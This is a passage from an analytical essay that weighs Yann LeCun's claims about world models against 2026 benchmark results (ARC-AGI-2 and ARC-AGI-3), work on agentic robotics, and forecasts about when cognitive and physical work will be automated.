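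The gains are uneven, though. Patel says current models are worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". Even within mathematics, most of the progress has been in finding proofs and counterexamples. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Someone who defines general intelligence by those abilities could accept every result above and still think something important is missing.

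### Unfamiliar games without instructions

A model might do well at mathematics because it has practised it so much. The ARC-AGI tests are a better guide to general ability because they use unfamiliar puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two members of the public, with no special training, solved each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, the harder version of the coloured-grid test.

In December 2025, the best commercial model verified by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, solved 37.6% of these puzzles (ARC Prize, 2025). In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

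ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to what LeCun cares about. The model enters an unfamiliar turn-based game without instructions, so it has to try actions, learn what they do, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. Scores depend heavily on how the test handles the model's memory, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes two setups. In the standard one, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

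| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | 92.5% | 7.8% | no official score |
| GPT-6 (September 2026) | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 (November 2026) | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

The ARC-AGI-3 scores are for the Sol version of GPT-5.6 and the Astra versions of the two later models. The 70.3% comes from ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

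GPT-5.6 scored low partly because the official test discarded the model's reasoning after every action, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains. The Provider Adapter is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, who remember their earlier thoughts, while the standard setup is fairer for comparing models from different companies. Even without the adapter, scores rose from 7.8% to 70.3% in about four months.

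ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also compares the model's play with that of about 500 members of the public. On 96% of levels, GPT-6 Astra with the Provider Adapter needed fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. ARC Prize had expected people to remain better at learning from few actions.

The model did this by describing each game in its own shorthand, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". It recorded where objects were, how they interacted and which actions to take next. In a separate setup that let it run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. These are action-conditioned world models, but the model wrote them itself, in symbols, while it played.

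These results are limited evidence about the need for visual data. The games are deterministic and have a fixed goal, so they are far simpler than a kitchen. GPT-6 is also not a text-only model. OpenAI's leading models have accepted images for years, so they must have trained on some. OpenAI does not usually disclose its training mixtures, and the 10% to 40% share of images in the multimodal models of 2024 is only a rough guide to the amount. The ARC-AGI scores are therefore evidence that current training mixtures are enough for this kind of reasoning, but not that text alone is. The controlled tests described earlier, in which pictures barely changed written reasoning, are better evidence on whether text is enough.

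### How LeCun's claims have fared

LeCun does not deny these successes. In slides from April 2026, he asked why systems that write code, pass the bar exam and win olympiads still can't tidy up after dinner, do the housework or learn to drive competently in 20 hours. He also advised researchers interested in human-level AI not to work on language models. In July, his view was that these models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence, which Dina summed up as "a dead end".

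In October LeCun told an audience in Seoul that AI's next breakthrough would not come from language models, according to IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He accepts that these models excel at programming and mathematics, which involve predictable sequences, but argues that most real-world information is much harder to predict. Another Chinese report, from 30 November, quotes him as saying that text-only training will never produce human-level AI.

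Taken literally, LeCun's prediction about the next breakthrough has already failed, because an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem at about the time he made it. He may have meant a different kind of breakthrough, but it is hard not to count such a large advance in mathematics.

The more serious failure concerns new problems. In his April slides, LeCun defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish new tasks with little or no training, and asks why AI systems can't solve a problem the first time they see it by searching for a solution. He also says that agents based on language models have "no way to imagine the effect of actions". Within five months, GPT-6 Astra was solving unfamiliar games in fewer actions than most people, by working out what its actions would do. ARC Prize has published example games, so OpenAI could have trained the model on similar ones, but the main scores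 come from games outside the public set.

LeCun can fairly reply that GPT-6 Astra succeeded by turning each game into symbols, which language models have always handled well. The main complaint in the slides is about noisy, continuous data such as video and sensor readings. In a sense, the game results support his emphasis on world models, since GPT-6 Astra did well by building one. But they count against the idea that a model has to learn to build one from video.

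The claim about physical skill still holds. No robot can clear the table in an unfamiliar house as reliably as a ten-year-old, and no car can drive itself everywhere a person can. But the 20-hour comparison leaves out what the learner already knows. By age 17, a person has spent about 90,000 waking hours seeing and moving. LeCun would agree, because a world model is meant to make later learning fast. GEN-1 supports this view, since it needed only about an hour of robot data per task after pretraining on human recordings. Its results also show that the gap between robots and people is narrowing, at least for simple tasks.

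The claim about text alone is nearly impossible to test, because the leading models no longer train on text alone. If one of them reached human level, LeCun could credit the images, while a critic could mainly credit the text and reinforcement learning. "Human level" is also vague, and LeCun himself says that human intelligence is highly specialised and that the phrase "artificial general intelligence" makes no sense. A system that learned to drive in 20 hours with no visual pretraining would refute him, but the absence of such a system so far is much weaker evidence that he is right.

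### General models as robot engineers

Even if physical skill remains AI's weakest area, video and robot data may not be the only way to improve it. General models are already good at programming, which is much of the work of building a robot system.

*I changed my mind about world models* (Lorica, 2026) describes an approach that Goldberg's group calls agentic robotics. In the group's Graph-as-Policy system, coding agents assemble a robot's program from existing modules for perception, grasping and planning movements. The agents run the program in a simulator, find the module that fails and change it, without retraining the whole system as the developers of a VLA might have to. On one benchmark, a program assembled by the agents performed nearly as well as one built by robotics experts.

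The group has also used a general model to build the simulator. Goldberg gave the model a physics engine and a short video of a robot using a sponge to clean ink from a metal bar. The model built a simulation of the scene, and agents used it to improve the robot's program before running it on the real robot. In one trial the robot knocked the bar over, because nobody can reliably infer a metal bar's mass from a short video, however well they reason. The robot could have estimated the mass by gently pushing the bar. A robot that can measure what it needs may therefore require much less prior data than one that has to learn everything from recordings.

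At Goldberg's company, Ambi Robotics, agents analysed 500 events from its parcel-sorting robots and developed three possible improvements in about ten hours. The company then tested all three in customers' warehouses for ten days. Two slowed the robots down. The third raised output by 4.2 packages an hour, and Ambi says it has installed that one on 30% of its American fleet.

The agents were wrong more often than they were right, so the physical tests were essential. They also took most of the time. If a share s of a project can't be accelerated and the rest becomes k times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

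1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

Ten hours of analysis and ten days of tests add up to 250 hours, so even if the agents had worked instantly, the project would have finished only about 4% sooner. A company with a large fleet can test many ideas at once, and a good simulator can weed out some of the bad ones, so this isn't a firm limit on the approach. But smarter agents would soon be held up by the time robots need to run the tests.

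This route also relies on visual data, because the modules for perception and grasping are usually neural networks already trained on images. But it might avoid the need for the vast collection of robot experience that companies such as Generalist AI and Rhoda are trying to gather or replace.

Lorica concludes that developers of world models must now show what a learned world model adds to a general model, ordinary robotics software and a physics engine. That seems right for warehouses, where the robot and its surroundings stay much the same. Lorica acknowledges that open-ended handling of objects is much harder. Goldberg's own doubts about simulated physics also apply to such handling, and the best results so far come from policies trained on large amounts of recorded movement.

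### What forecasters assume

Video and robot data play little part in the best-known recent forecasts.

| Forecast | Main prediction | Role of video and robot data |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers, probably in 2027 | None of the main methods uses them |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 | Not part of the main argument |
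| Ege Erdil | Full automation, with a median date of 2040 | Indirect, through doubts about progress with a fixed supply of real data |
| Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* | Shortage of text surmountable up to 2030 | Visual data help to make up the shortage |

Lifland and colleagues use several methods, mostly extrapolating trends in AI research. One extends the recent improvement in AI's judgement about which experiments to run, and puts the milestone by the end of 2027. Another extends Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated, and gives late 2027. A third extends researchers' own reports of how much faster AI makes them, and gives mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) also used the length of coding tasks that AI can complete and the revenue of AI companies.

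Leaving out physical data is reasonable for this milestone, because AI researchers work mostly on computers. It would be a mistake only if models needed physical experience to become good researchers, and there is little sign of that. The forecast's reliance on METR's estimate is a greater weakness. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the project's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November.

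The forecast's next milestone is harder to interpret because it may not include physical work. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. But they also describe such AI as able to automate all white-collar work, which excludes the work of cooks, nurses and builders. Patel's "every field" is ambiguous in the same way.

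Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives data more weight than Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project does. In a debate hosted by Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil put the chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They disagree mainly over whether AI could keep improving itself for a long time with a fixed stock of computers and a roughly fixed amount of non-synthetic data. Erdil thinks the evidence that it could is too weak to justify much confidence. Kokotajlo expects automated researchers to find ways of learning from far less data.

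A large new supply of useful video or robot data would relax one of those limits and so could shorten Erdil's forecast, but only if the data improved general ability. If they improved only robots' movements, the supply of data for research and reasoning would be as fixed as before.

The same distinction applies to Epoch AI's forecast, which counts visual data towards the supply for general pretraining. The experiments with pictures give reason to discount that contribution, but the forecast can still hold without it, because it also relies on synthetic data, which has become more useful since the forecast was made.

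### A separate curve for physical work

A forecaster who thinks that robots will improve at their own rate needs two dates. Full automation arrives at the later of the two:

T_full = max(T_cognitive, T_physical)

The probability of full automation by a given year is the probability that cognitive work is automated by then, multiplied by the probability that robots can also do nearly all manual work if that happens. The range for white-collar work before 2028 is 35% to 65%. If the second probability were 10% (an invented figure), the probability of full automation before 2028 would be 3.5% to 6.5%, while the forecast for AI researchers would not change.

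The two dates are linked, though, because automated engineers could work on robots. Suppose that at the end of 2027 robotics still needs ten years of work at its present speed, and that 40% of this time goes on physical tests and manufacturing that AI can't speed up. If AI then began doing everything else ten times faster, the work would take 4 + 0.6 = 4.6 years, and robots would be ready in the middle of 2032 rather than at the end of 2037. Making the engineers infinitely fast would save only about seven more months. These figures are also invented, but they show why the share of time spent on physical work can matter more than how clever the AI becomes.

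Recorded data could reduce that share. A robot that has learned from millions of hours of video might need fewer tests in each new home, and an accurate simulator would let engineers reject bad designs before building them. Video and robot data could therefore bring full automation sooner without making any model better at reasoning.

Slow progress on physical tasks would also delay some intellectual work, such as drug research, because a model may propose a hundred experiments in an hour, but a person or machine still has to carry them out. AI research is less affected, and mathematics hardly at all, which may be partly why they have advanced so fast.

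Early progress in robotics could also be misleading. Erdil expects AI to control robots well enough by next year to fold laundry at roughly human speed, but his median date for full automation is still 2040. Simple chores in a familiar setting are a small part of what people do with their hands, so automating the rest could take much longer than a year or two after the first competent laundry robot.
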